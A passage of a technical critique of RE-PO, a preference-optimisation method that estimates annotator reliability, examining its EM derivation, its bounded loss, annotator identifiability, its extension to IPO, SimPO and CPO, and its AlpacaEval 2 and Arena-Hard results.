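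RE-PO also mutes correct labels that contradict a mistaken model, because the push depends on p and η and not on whether the label is right. At S = −5, DPO would correct the model with a push of 0.99, while RE-PO uses 0.05. Muting protects the model from wrong labels but gives up much of what the model could learn from these correct ones, so it is a good trade only if the model is usually right when it disagrees strongly with a label.

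### A single loss with a ceiling

The E-step and the gradient step can be collapsed into one. The model's contribution to the likelihood of a label is ησ(S) + (1 − η)σ(−S), so consider the loss

ℓ(S) = −log( ησ(S) + (1 − η)σ(−S) ).

The slope of σ(S) is p(1 − p), and the slope of σ(−S) is the same with a minus sign. Differentiating ℓ therefore gives a downhill push of

p(1 − p)(2η − 1) / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)),

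which is w − p. A gradient step on L_w, with w computed from the current model, is identical to a gradient step on ℓ. The result is an instance of a general property of models with hidden variables. As *A review of Monte Carlo-based versions of the EM algorithm* (2024) sets out, the gradient of the log-likelihood of the observed data equals the average gradient one would get with the hidden data filled in, where the average runs over their probable values.

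RE-PO's training is gradient descent on one loss. Cao and colleagues motivate EM by the sum inside the logarithm, which they say makes direct optimisation intractable. The sum does rule out a closed-form solution for the best parameters, but neural networks have none anyway, and gradient training needs only the derivative, which takes one line. Chen and colleagues had already maximised the Crowd-BT likelihood directly. The moving-average update of η is also a gradient step on the log-likelihood, because the difference between the average w and the current η equals the slope of the log-likelihood in η multiplied by η(1 − η)/N, where N is the number of labels. EM supplies an interpretation of the method, a convenient step size for η, and a confidence for each label that people can inspect.

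The loss ℓ is robust to wrong labels because it levels off at −log(1 − η) as S becomes more negative, while DPO's loss grows without bound. At a reliability of η = 0.9, ℓ levels off at 2.30. Moving S from −10 to −5 then lowers the DPO loss by 5 but ℓ by only 0.05, so shifting toward a label that the model strongly contradicts barely reduces ℓ. The bound rises with reliability, from 0.92 at η = 0.6 to 4.61 at η = 0.99. At η = 1 there is no bound, and ℓ is the DPO loss.

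The loss also changes the margin that training converges to when labels conflict. In the earlier example of a pair with many labels, a fifth of them wrong, DPO converges to a margin of 1.39 and a probability of 0.8. With η at 0.9, RE-PO converges to a margin of 1.95 and a probability of 0.875, because it attributes some of the disagreement to labeling errors. With η at 0.8, it attributes all of the disagreement to errors, and the margin grows without limit.

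The equivalence holds only if the gradient step treats w as a constant. Cho and colleagues also hold the weights constant in their own method, so that the model cannot reduce the loss by changing its own assignment of labels. In RE-PO, letting the gradient flow through w would add w(1 − w)S to the push. At p = 0.05 and η = 0.9, that turns a push of 0.27 towards the label into one of 0.37 away from it. The push would reverse for every label with a p below about 0.14, and the model would grow more confident that these labels were wrong simply because it already disagreed with them.

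### When the reliability is updated

The second version of the paper, from October 2025, gives two incompatible accounts of when η changes. In the algorithm, η changes with every mini-batch. In the description of the experiments, it started at 0.9 and changed only after the single training epoch had ended. The same passage gives 0.1 as the rate of a moving average over the language model's parameters, but elsewhere α = 0.1 is the rate for the annotators' reliabilities.

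If η changed only after the last gradient step, it stayed at 0.9 throughout training, and the estimate did not affect the trained model. The experiments would then have compared DPO with a fixed loss that has a ceiling at 2.30. A gain over DPO would be evidence only for the ceiling, not for learning reliabilities during training.

The paper's test of α is evidence against this reading. Cao and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 1 and found that the length-controlled win rate on one benchmark ranged from 30.1% to 35.5%. If η had stayed fixed during training, α could not have affected the model, and the whole 5.4-point spread would be random variation between runs, larger than most of the gains in the paper. They also state on their project page that practical training uses reliability updates suited to mini-batches. The sentence about the epoch is probably a mistake, but anyone reproducing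 the results would have to choose between the two procedures.

### Running time

RE-PO should add almost no computation or memory to DPO. DPO already computes the four log-probabilities that make up S, and the loss for the swapped label uses the same S with its sign changed. The only additions are a few arithmetic operations per pair and one stored number per annotator.

Cao and colleagues timed eight combinations of model and training method, running each three times on eight A800 graphics processors, and found that RE-PO slowed training by about 11% on average. The effect varied widely between combinations. With DPO on Mistral-7B, RE-PO cut training time by 8%, from 7,138 to 6,588 seconds. With SimPO, a variant that doesn't use the frozen copy, it increased training time on the same model by 40%, from 5,383 to 7,557 seconds.

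They attribute the apparent savings to variation between runs. This is hard to accept because the standard deviations for DPO on Mistral-7B were 21 and 2 seconds, while the difference was 550 seconds. A systematic difference, such as in the code or data handling, is a better explanation and may also account for part of SimPO's slowdown. Nothing in the algorithm would make training 8% faster or 40% slower. The timings at least show that the method is practical, since even the slowest of these runs took under three hours.

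### Two labels that RE-PO distrusted

Cao and colleagues illustrate what the method detects with two pairs that have very low confidence (w of about 0.037 and 0.011). In both, the chosen answer continues after completing the task. This is usually a fault, so a reader would probably agree that the labels are doubtful.

These values of w imply that the model disagrees very strongly with the label. At a reliability η of 0.9, a w of 0.037 corresponds to a p of 0.004 and a margin of −5.46. The margin is β times a difference in log-probabilities, and Cao and colleagues set β to 0.01, so the difference is about −550. Training has therefore shifted the odds towards the rejected answer by a factor of about e^550 relative to the frozen copy. For a w of 0.011, the margin is −6.70 and the difference about −670. Assuming a lower reliability makes these differences only moderately smaller. At η = 0.6,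 the difference for the first pair would still be about −370.

Such gaps are plausible only because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If an answer has 500 extra tokens and each is now a third as likely under the model as before, those tokens alone contribute about −550. A short answer would need a much larger change per token to reach the same total. Long answers can therefore produce extreme values of w much more easily than short ones, so length may explain these two verdicts.

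The margin can be large without reflecting any judgement of quality. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.5. A chosen answer of 1,500 tokens then loses 750 and a rejected answer of 400 tokens loses 200. The margin is −5.5 and w is 0.035, almost exactly the published value for the first pair, although the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the two answers. If every token became more likely instead, the long chosen answer would receive a w close to 1. Length magnifies the margin in both directions, so it can explain the size of the disagreement, but it explains the sign only in combination with a general shift in token probabilities.

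The more favourable reading is that the model learned from other pairs to avoid rambling and recognised it here. Cho and colleagues list length among the superficial cues that bias preference labels, so an annotator with a taste for long answers could well have chosen these two by mistake. Both readings predict a low w for a long, rambling answer, so these examples cannot distinguish between them. Dividing each answer's change in log-probability by its number of tokens would help. If the drift were uniform across tokens, the difference between the two answers would vanish, but if the model had learned to avoid the surplus text, a difference would remain. Low-confidence pairs in which the chosen answer is shorter would also be informative.

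The extreme values of w also call for caution because they depend on β, which developers choose to control how far the model drifts from its starting point, not to make its probabilities accurate. Taken literally, a w of 0.011 means that the label is 99% certain to be wrong. But with a log-probability gap of −100 and η at 0.9, a β of 0.01 gives a w of 0.77, while a β of 0.1 gives 0.0004. Training with a different β would also change the gap, which would partly offset this effect, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the two cancel. The ranking of labels by w may still be useful even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but RE-PO also averages the probabilities to estimate η, so their absolute size matters.

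## Whether annotator error can be told apart from a close call

Suppose seven in ten annotators choose answer A over answer B. The two answers may be close in quality, and the other three annotators prefer B. Or A may be clearly better, and the three made mistakes. RE-PO has to divide the disagreement between these explanations, because the label confidence w depends on both the model's probability p and the annotator's reliability η. Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO finds the correct η, but their proof assumes that the model's p is already correct.

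### The theorem and its premise

The proof concerns the update that replaces η with the average label confidence. For an unlimited supply of one annotator's labels, call that average

T(η) = average of pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

Theorem 4.1 assumes that p equals the true preference probability on every pair and differs from 0.5 on at least one. Under these assumptions, repeating the update from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1 converges to the annotator's true reliability.

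The proof first shows that the true reliability is a fixed point, meaning the update leaves it unchanged. If p and η are both correct, each w is the correct probability that its label is right. The average of these probabilities is the true share of right labels, η.

We still need to rule out other fixed points. The slope of the average log-likelihood in η is (T(η) − η) / (η(1 − η)), so the update leaves η unchanged exactly where the slope is zero. The second derivative is minus the average of (2p − 1)² / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))², which is negative unless every p is 0.5. A strictly concave curve has zero slope at no more than one point, so that point must be the true reliability. EM never lowers the likelihood, so the updates move towards it.

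For example, suppose the true preference probability is 0.9 on every pair and the annotator's reliability is 0.8. The annotator then picks the favoured answer 74% of the time. If the reliability estimate starts at 0.5, the updates give 0.69, 0.76 and 0.78; if it starts at 0.9, they give 0.86 and 0.83. Both sequences converge to 0.80.

If the labels stay the same but the model gives the favoured answers a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.9, the updates converge to a reliability of 0.98. If it gives them 0.99, the updates converge to 0.74. The likelihood is still concave and the procedure still converges, but the estimate is wrong. It is too high when the model is underconfident and too low when the model is overconfident.

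The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise. Preference training is supposed to produce the true preference probabilities, so a developer who already had them would have little need for the labels.

### One set of labels, many explanations

When p is unknown too, the labels determine only q, the rate at which annotators choose A. Subtracting one half from both sides of q = pη + (1 − p)(1 − η) and doubling gives

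2q − 1 = (2p − 1)(2η − 1).

Any p and η with the right product fit the data equally well. These are some of the explanations for a q of 0.7:

| Reliability η | Preference probability p | Margin for A | w of a label for A | w of a label for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | unbounded | 1.00 | 0.00 |

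In the top row nobody made a mistake, and in the bottom row everyone who chose B did. Collecting more votes on the pair would give a more precise estimate of q, but it wouldn't help us determine which row is correct.

Every row is a fixed point of RE-PO's update. A share q of the labels are for A, with confidence pη/q, and the rest are for B, with confidence (1 − p)η/(1 − q), so the average confidence is pη + (1 − p)η = η. Where training stops therefore depends on the starting value of η, the step sizes and the length of training.

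Swartz and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a single doctor's ratings. Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, prove that this ambiguity usually leaves even the best classifier undetermined. Their one exception is a problem with two equally common classes.

Preference data can meet that condition, since a developer can put the two answers in random order. The table reflects this by making A the preferred answer in every row. As long as annotators are right more often than wrong, the labels show which answer the consensus favours, but not how strongly. DPO's margin depends on that strength, so η also determines how far training sharpens a majority view.

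Comparing annotators gives a little more information. If two of them label the same kind of pairs, and one favours A 70% of the time and the other 60%, then 2η − 1 is twice as large for the first. Their reliabilities could be 1 and 0.75, or 0.8 and 0.65, so such labels can rank annotators by reliability but can't show how reliable each one is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* for a related model, in which each expert has a trust value that multiplies the difference between two scores. The experts need not label the same pairs. Once the largest trust value is fixed at 1, only the mirror-image ambiguity seen in Crowd-BT remains.

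### User votes on answers from two models

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but nobody checks whether they read the answers. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose generating the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. A user who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random.

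They give each user an attentiveness a between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that an attentive person prefers the stronger model's answer, the user votes for it with probability

1/2 + a(p − 1/2).

RE-PO's formula for the probability of a label can be written as 1/2 + (2η − 1)(p − 1/2), so attentiveness, a, is 2η − 1. A user who pays attention with probability a and otherwise tosses a coin reports the true preference with probability a + (1 − a)/2, which equals η. Restricting a to values from 0 to 1 excludes users who are wrong more often than right.

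Averaged over a user's prompts, the expected share of votes for the stronger model is 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2), where a is the user's attentiveness and μ is the share that a fully attentive user would give it. The method uses only the vote tally, not the prompts or answers. If μ is 0.8, a user who chooses the stronger model 65% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5, or a reliability of 0.75. With 50 votes, the standard error of that 65% share is about seven percentage points, so the standard error of the estimate of a is more than 0.2.

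Cai and Li therefore also estimate how attentiveness is distributed across users. Their E-step combines each user's votes with the current distribution to find which values of a are plausible for that user. The M-step refits the distribution to the results. They try a distribution with two types of user, casual and attentive, and a smooth Beta distribution. In simulations with μ given and 200 users casting 50 votes each, parameter errors reached 12% for the two-type distribution and 20% for the Beta distribution. With 800 users and 200 votes each, the errors were at most 0.5%.

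The procedure has the same ambiguity as RE-PO. In Cai and Li's example, a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 is indistinguishable from a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ = 1, because both vote for the stronger model 60% of the time. In RE-PO's terms, the reliability could be 1 or 0.6.

Cai and Li use outside information to decide between the explanations. A developer who knows that μ is at most 0.7 can add a penalty that rules out the second one. For most of the paper, they assume that μ is known and the same for every user, and they suggest measuring it on a few tens of prompts labelled by engineers or language experts. With fifty labels, an estimate of 0.74 for μ would have a standard error of 0.06, about a quarter of its distance from 0.5. Every user's estimated attentiveness would then be off by a similar proportion, but the ranking of users would hardly change. This fits their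 simulations, in which they identified the more attentive half of users about as well with only a rough prior for μ as with its exact value.

If we assume that attentiveness follows a suitable distribution, we can even estimate a shared μ from the votes alone. With a Beta distribution, for example, some users are arbitrarily close to fully attentive, so with enough users and votes the highest vote shares approach μ. This no longer works if μ varies freely between users, because someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, would look inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic or estimating each user's μ with a reward model.

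Cai and Li's training experiments used simulated users, usually 400, with about 50 pairs each. A reward model supplied the choices an attentive user would make, and coin tosses replaced some of them at a rate that depended on the user's attentiveness. Cai and Li then trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, either on all the votes or only on those from the 80% of users ranked most attentive. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model beat the original.

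| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all votes | Filtered by estimated attentiveness | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When one model writes both answers, as in the bottom row, attentive and careless users both split their votes evenly. The filter can't tell them apart, so it adds nothing, whereas knowing the users' true attentiveness would have added eight points.

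In the top row, the users were hardly needed, because always choosing the 7B model's answer would have matched the reward model on 98% of pairs, while the simulated users matched it on about 88%. The middle row is better evidence for the method, because the same rule would have matched on only 74% of pairs. Across eight combinations of trained model, dataset and user population, filtering raised the win rate by one to eight points. But the simulated attentive user always chose the answer with the higher score, however small the difference, so no pair was a close call for that user.

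### What can separate the two

One remedy is to find pairs on which the true preference is certain. At p = 1, the formula reduces to q = η, so the share of annotators who choose the better answer equals their reliability. Researchers who study noisy labels call such items anchor points. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) describes the usual way to find them, which is to train a classifier on the noisy labels and use the items it predicts most confidently as anchors.

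If the anchor is not certain, the estimate is wrong. With a reliability of 0.9 and a p of 0.95, annotators choose the better answer 86% of the time, and the recipe would give a reliability of 0.86. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) gives an example in which a small error in the estimated noise rates changes the inferred class of an item. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) criticise relying on a neural network's probability at a single point. They select a group of items that appear certain and count the recorded labels in it. The sampling error shrinks as the group grows, but a bias remains if no items are truly certain.

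RE-PO uses anchors implicitly. When the model's p is close to 0 or 1, w is also close to 0 or 1 for any moderate η. So if the model is very confident, an annotator's estimated reliability is roughly how often they agree with the model.

Anchor points also work only if annotators err as often on obvious pairs as on hard ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two models of a careless annotator. In one, the annotator labels at random some of the time, so errors occur even when the better answer is obvious. In the other, carelessness shrinks the perceived difference between the answers, so errors disappear when the actual difference is large enough. Under the second model, almost every annotator would look perfect on anchor points.

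Golden questions, which are pairs with trusted labels, test annotators directly. A hundred of them would measure a reliability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03. They too need to be clear-cut, because on a pair with p = 0.7, two faultless people who each answer according to that probability would disagree 42% of the time. Cai and Li add that golden questions do not suit ordinary chatbot users, since the platform does not choose what they ask.

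Restricting the model can help tell annotator error from a close call without any trusted labels. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A over B, and 70% choose B over a third answer, C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true odds of A over C are the true odds of A over B multiplied by those of B over C. If annotators never err, 84% should choose A over C. That falls to 78% if their reliability is 0.8, and to 70% if it is 0.7. One more comparison can therefore determine η if Bradley–Terry is correct. However, differences in taste among annotators could also lower the share who choose A over C, even if none of them make errors.

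A language model can fit labels far more freely than a model with only three scores. With one label per pair, a model that can fit every pair separately reaches the highest possible likelihood by memorising all the labels and setting η to 1. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, add further flexibility by estimating a separate reliability for each label. They rely on most labels being correct and penalise departures from full reliability.

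Held-out data offers some protection. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes fitting a reward to one part of the comparisons, freezing it, and then estimating the flip rate and a new scale for the reward from the rest. The reward can't fit those remaining comparisons by having memorised their labels, and rescaling can correct a model that is overconfident throughout. RE-PO's single epoch gives similar protection against memorised labels, but it doesn't correct the scale.

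Repeated labels, as in the Dawid–Skene model, are the classic remedy, but they help only if each pair has one fixed true preference that all its annotators try to report. If each person has their own preference, and a share p prefer A, more votes only make the estimate of q more precise. Where repeated labels are missing, *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) uses the labels of an item's two nearest neighbours instead.

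Even a perfect estimate of p would not show which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues consider the case where the true margin d is known and a label is equally likely to be faithful or flipped. The best possible test for a flip still errs with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), which is 30% at p = 0.7 and 5% at p = 0.95. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of n pairs requires margins of order log n. For 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11, which corresponds to p = 0.99998. On close pairs, w can therefore be at best an accurate probability.

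### RE-PO's test with artificial errors

Cao and colleagues tested whether RE-PO recovers annotators' known reliabilities by randomly flipping preference labels in UltraFeedback. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model chosen to converge quickly, and defined an annotator's true reliability as how often the annotator's labels matched GPT-4o's. In one experiment, they made a single annotator's labels steadily noisier. In the other, they flipped more and more of one annotator's labels and left a second annotator's unchanged. RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true values in both experiments, and its estimate for the unchanged annotator stayed steady as the other's fell.

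This shows that the update works when its assumptions about errors hold. Random flips are the kind of noise that RE-PO assumes. They are easy to detect because they are unrelated to the text, so the model cannot learn to predict them, and because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. But an annotator who favours long answers makes errors that follow a pattern. The model can learn that pattern and then treat the errors as part of the consensus.

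The downward trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. Flipping a share f of the labels multiplies 2η − 1 by 1 − 2f, whatever its original value, so a method that misjudged the original reliability could still show a convincing decline as the flips increased. The match in level is more informative, but it is judged against another language model, GPT-4o. GPT-4 produced the original UltraFeedback labels, so any bias the two models share counts as correct.

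The experiment with two annotators also had the advantage that each annotator had a copy of the same dataset, so the model was trained on every pair with both its original label and the possibly flipped one. Ordinary preference data with one label per pair lacks this direct check on wrong labels.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge badly misaligned base models as a limitation. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 on 60% of pairs, and the right answer 0.9 on the rest. If those probabilities stayed fixed, RE-PO's updates would give a perfect annotator a reliability of 0.375. RE-PO would then push against every label from that annotator, including those on the 40% of pairs the model had right. DPO training doesn't start this way, because each answer in a pair begins with a probability of 0.5. But the model could generalise badly from the first batches, and RE-PO could then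 discount the labels that could have corrected it.

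## Applying RE-PO to IPO, SimPO and CPO

DPO directly supplies the preference probability p that RE-PO needs. Cao and colleagues also combine RE-PO with three of DPO's successors: Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO). Their losses do not contain a probability that sums to 1 over the two possible labels, so Cao and colleagues construct one. This changes what each method trains the model to do, even if every label is correct.

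### What the three methods change in DPO

IPO addresses a form of overfitting. If all the labels on a pair agree, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is best, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this can easily happen when a fifth of people would disagree, because a pair with only a few labels may get a unanimous vote by chance. They add that RLHF suffers less in practice, since its reward models tend to underfit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) traces the problem to DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper limit and can outweigh the penalty for drifting. IPO instead maximises a preference probability, which cannot exceed 1. Let h be the log-ratio difference, the margin before multiplication by β, so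 that S = βh. The IPO loss is

L = (h − 1/(2β))².

This loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), which is 50 when β is 0.01. Cao and colleagues call it a squared hinge loss, but a hinge loss would have no effect once h passed the target, whereas IPO pulls h back. The target is relative to the frozen copy, so a model can reach it exactly and still give the rejected answer the higher probability if the frozen copy favoured that answer strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows.

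SimPO removes the frozen copy, which takes up memory during training and plays no part when the finished model writes an answer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains this average directly. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, it defines a lead u and a loss:

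u = β( log π(y⁺) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻) / |y⁻| ), L = −log σ(u − γ).

When Meng and colleagues left out the division by length, the model wrote longer and worse answers. The positive constant γ is a target margin, so a larger lead is needed to reach the same loss. As they increased γ, quality first improved and then declined. They recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 and a β between 2 and 2.5.

CPO, which comes from machine translation, also removes the frozen copy, but it uses total log-probabilities and adds a second term:

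d = log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻), L = −log σ(βd) − λ log π(y⁺).

The first term can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops more. The second term counteracts this by rewarding a higher likelihood for the chosen answer. Its weight λ is 1 in Cao and colleagues' version. CPO and SimPO are similar enough that Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer*, a widely used training tool, offers SimPO as an option with λ set to 0.

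### Turning a loss into a probability

Cao and colleagues assume that the probability of each preference is proportional to e^(−loss). If L⁺ is the loss for the recorded label and L⁻ is the loss for the same pair with the label swapped, then

p = e^(−L⁺) / (e^(−L⁺) + e^(−L⁻)) = σ(L⁻ − L⁺).

For DPO, L⁺ is −log σ(S) and L⁻ is −log σ(−S). The difference L⁻ − L⁺ is log(σ(S)/σ(−S)), which equals S, so p is σ(S) and the recipe gives the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

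From here RE-PO works as it does with DPO, but with an induced loss in place of the original L⁺:

−log p = L⁺ + log( e^(−L⁺) + e^(−L⁻) ).

In DPO the two exponentials are σ(S) and σ(−S), which sum to 1, so the extra term is zero. In the other three methods the sum varies with the model's weights, so the extra term has its own gradient. Cao and colleagues work out only the DPO case. They concede in the final version that the induced objective can differ from the original when the loss is not a likelihood.

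### IPO becomes DPO with a different β

Swapping the label changes the sign of h, so the swapped IPO loss is (h + 1/(2β))². Subtracting the recorded loss cancels the squares and leaves 2h/β. The induced probability is

p = σ(2h/β).

The induced loss, −log σ(2h/β), is the DPO loss with 2/β in place of β, so applying RE-PO to IPO is the same as applying it to DPO with a different β. This removes IPO's finite target for h. When a label is fully trusted, h can again grow without limit, which IPO was meant to prevent.

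The table shows how strongly each loss pushes h upwards when β is 0.01, the value Cao and colleagues give for DPO and its variants.

| Log-ratio difference h | IPO | Induced loss, η = 1 | RE-PO, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 100.1 | 200.0 | 0.07 |
| −0.01 | 100.0 | 176.2 | 86.0 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.01 | 100.0 | 23.8 | 20.9 |
| 0.05 | 99.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The losses start out alike but diverge almost immediately. At h = 0.05, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have risen by only 5% relative to the frozen copy. IPO is still nearly as far from its target as when it started, but the gradient of the induced loss is already close to zero. At h = −0.05, RE-PO gives the label almost no weight. In a 500-token answer, an average change of 0.0001 per token is enough to shift h by 0.05, so the first few updates could determine which labels RE-PO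 uses.

If the training code averaged log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, h would be hundreds of times smaller and this would happen more slowly. The result also depends on how one writes the loss. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the IPO loss as (βh − ½)², which is the earlier expression multiplied by β². This constant factor does not move the minimum, and AdamW, the optimiser Cao and colleagues used, largely cancels its effect on step size. The two expressions are therefore practically equivalent for ordinary training.

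The original and rescaled losses have very different effects in RE-PO. The rescaled loss gives an induced probability of σ(2βh), which rises 10,000 times more slowly with h than the original when β is 0.01. At IPO's target of h = 50, this probability is 0.73, whereas the original loss gives a value indistinguishable from 1. With the rescaled loss, RE-PO on IPO would be RE-PO on DPO with β at 0.02 instead of 0.01. Cao and colleagues use the original loss in their table, but nothing in the recipe itself is a reason to prefer it.

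### CPO loses its anchor

For CPO, the first term contributes βd to the difference between the swapped and recorded losses, just as in DPO. The second contributes λ log π(y⁺) − λ log π(y⁻), which is λd. The induced probability is therefore

p = σ((β + λ)d).

In the induced loss, CPO's reward for the chosen answer's likelihood remains only as part of the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If both log-probabilities fall by 10, the CPO loss rises by 10λ, but the induced loss does not change, so nothing in it stops the model from making both answers less likely.

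With λ at 1 and β at 0.01, CPO mainly trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. On a pair with d = −20, for example, it raises the chosen answer's log-probability with a strength of about 1.006 and lowers the rejected answer's with a strength of only 0.006. The induced loss, by contrast, pushes the two answers in opposite directions with equal strength.

In DPO, p starts at 0.5 for every pair. Because CPO has no frozen copy, its starting p depends on the base model's log-probabilities, which are lower for longer answers. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens, the rejected one has 350, and the average log-probability per token is −0.4 in both. Then d is −20 and p is about two in a billion. At a reliability of 0.9, RE-PO would give this label almost no weight from the start. If the chosen answer were the shorter one, p would be almost exactly 1, and the label would also have almost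 no effect. Only pairs with nearly equal total log-probabilities would contribute much to training.

The reliability estimate would also be distorted. The average w would roughly equal the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher total log-probability, and η would move towards that share. If the share were one half or less, RE-PO would ignore the labels or train against them. Cao and colleagues nevertheless report that RE-PO with CPO clearly improves on the base model. Either their chosen answers had the higher total often enough, or their code differs from the formula, for instance by averaging over tokens.

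### SimPO's target margin changes its role

Swapping the label in SimPO changes the sign of u but not of γ, so the swapped loss is −log σ(−u − γ). The recipe gives the odds

p / (1 − p) = (1 + e^(γ+u)) / (1 + e^(γ−u)).

With γ at 0, the right-hand side is e^u, as in Bradley–Terry. With a positive γ, the original σ(u − γ) is not a consistent probability. For example, at u = 0 and γ = 1, it gives each answer a 27% chance of being preferred, which leaves 46% unassigned. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a margin a home advantage. In SimPO the rejected answer always has this advantage, so it depends on the label rather than on a schedule, as it would in a sports league. The recipe rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, so p is 0.5 at u = 0 for any γ.

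The margin is then no longer a simple shift. The table gives the upward push on u for γ = 1 and for SimPO without a margin.

| Lead u | SimPO, γ = 1 | Induced loss, γ = 1, η = 1 | SimPO, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

SimPO's margin keeps pushing the model to widen its lead on pairs it already ranks correctly. In the induced loss, this extra push is gone by u = 1, and at u = 2 the loss pushes less than one with no margin. For large leads, p approaches σ(u + γ), so γ has the opposite sign from its sign in SimPO.

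The margin γ also affects the confidence w that RE-PO assigns to a label. At u = −2 and a reliability of 0.9, raising γ from 0 to 1 lowers w from 0.55 to 0.37. Raising γ to require a larger lead would therefore also make RE-PO give less weight to labels that contradict the model.

### Separating the loss from the treatment of noise

If RE-PO with IPO outperforms plain IPO, the improvement could come from modelling label errors or from replacing IPO's loss with the induced one. A third training run, using the induced loss with η fixed at 1, would separate the two effects. Every w is then 1, so the model trains on −log p alone. Comparing this run with plain IPO would measure the effect of the new loss, and comparing it with RE-PO would measure the effect of modelling label errors. The same applies to SimPO and CPO. For DPO, the induced loss is the original one, so comparing RE-PO with plain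 DPO already isolates the effect of modelling label errors.

The extra run would need no new code, because if η starts at 1, the average confidence is also 1 and the update keeps η at 1. Cao and colleagues varied the starting value, but only up to 0.99 and only with DPO.

Each run would also need its own search for a good β. In their timing experiments, Cao and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule, batch size and other optimisation settings for each method and its RE-PO version. Equal settings do not ensure a fair comparison here, because β sets the target in IPO but the steepness of a logistic curve in the induced loss. Meng and colleagues found that tuning was crucial for every method of this kind they tested.

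Another option is to keep the original losses and weight them directly, as wL⁺ + (1 − w)L⁻. For IPO, this gives, up to an additive constant, a squared loss with its target at (2w − 1)/(2β). With β at 0.01, the target would be 50 for a fully trusted label, 40 at w = 0.9 and 0 at w = 0.5. The target margin would be smaller for doubtful labels, and the method would reduce to plain IPO when every w is 1. However, the model's update would no longer follow from the likelihood used to compute w, so EM's guarantee that the likelihood never falls would not apply even with full-data training.

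## RE-PO's gains on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard

Cao and colleagues trained two small chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using each of DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO with and without RE-PO. The RE-PO version scored higher in all 24 comparisons on two automatic benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Reward models had labelled the training pairs and a language model judged the answers on both benchmarks, so no person compared any answers in training or testing.

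### AlpacaEval 2 and its length correction

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 fairly simple English instructions. The model under test answers each one, and a judge, GPT-4 Turbo (an OpenAI model from late 2023), compares that answer with its own. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself.

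The judge has a strong taste for long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They corrected for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

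P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ( θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψ g_x ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the reference, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh flattens out, making an already long answer longer has little further effect. The coefficient φ measures how much length influences the judge. The last term accounts for the difficulty g_x of prompt x, which Dubois and colleagues estimated once from all the models on the leaderboard.

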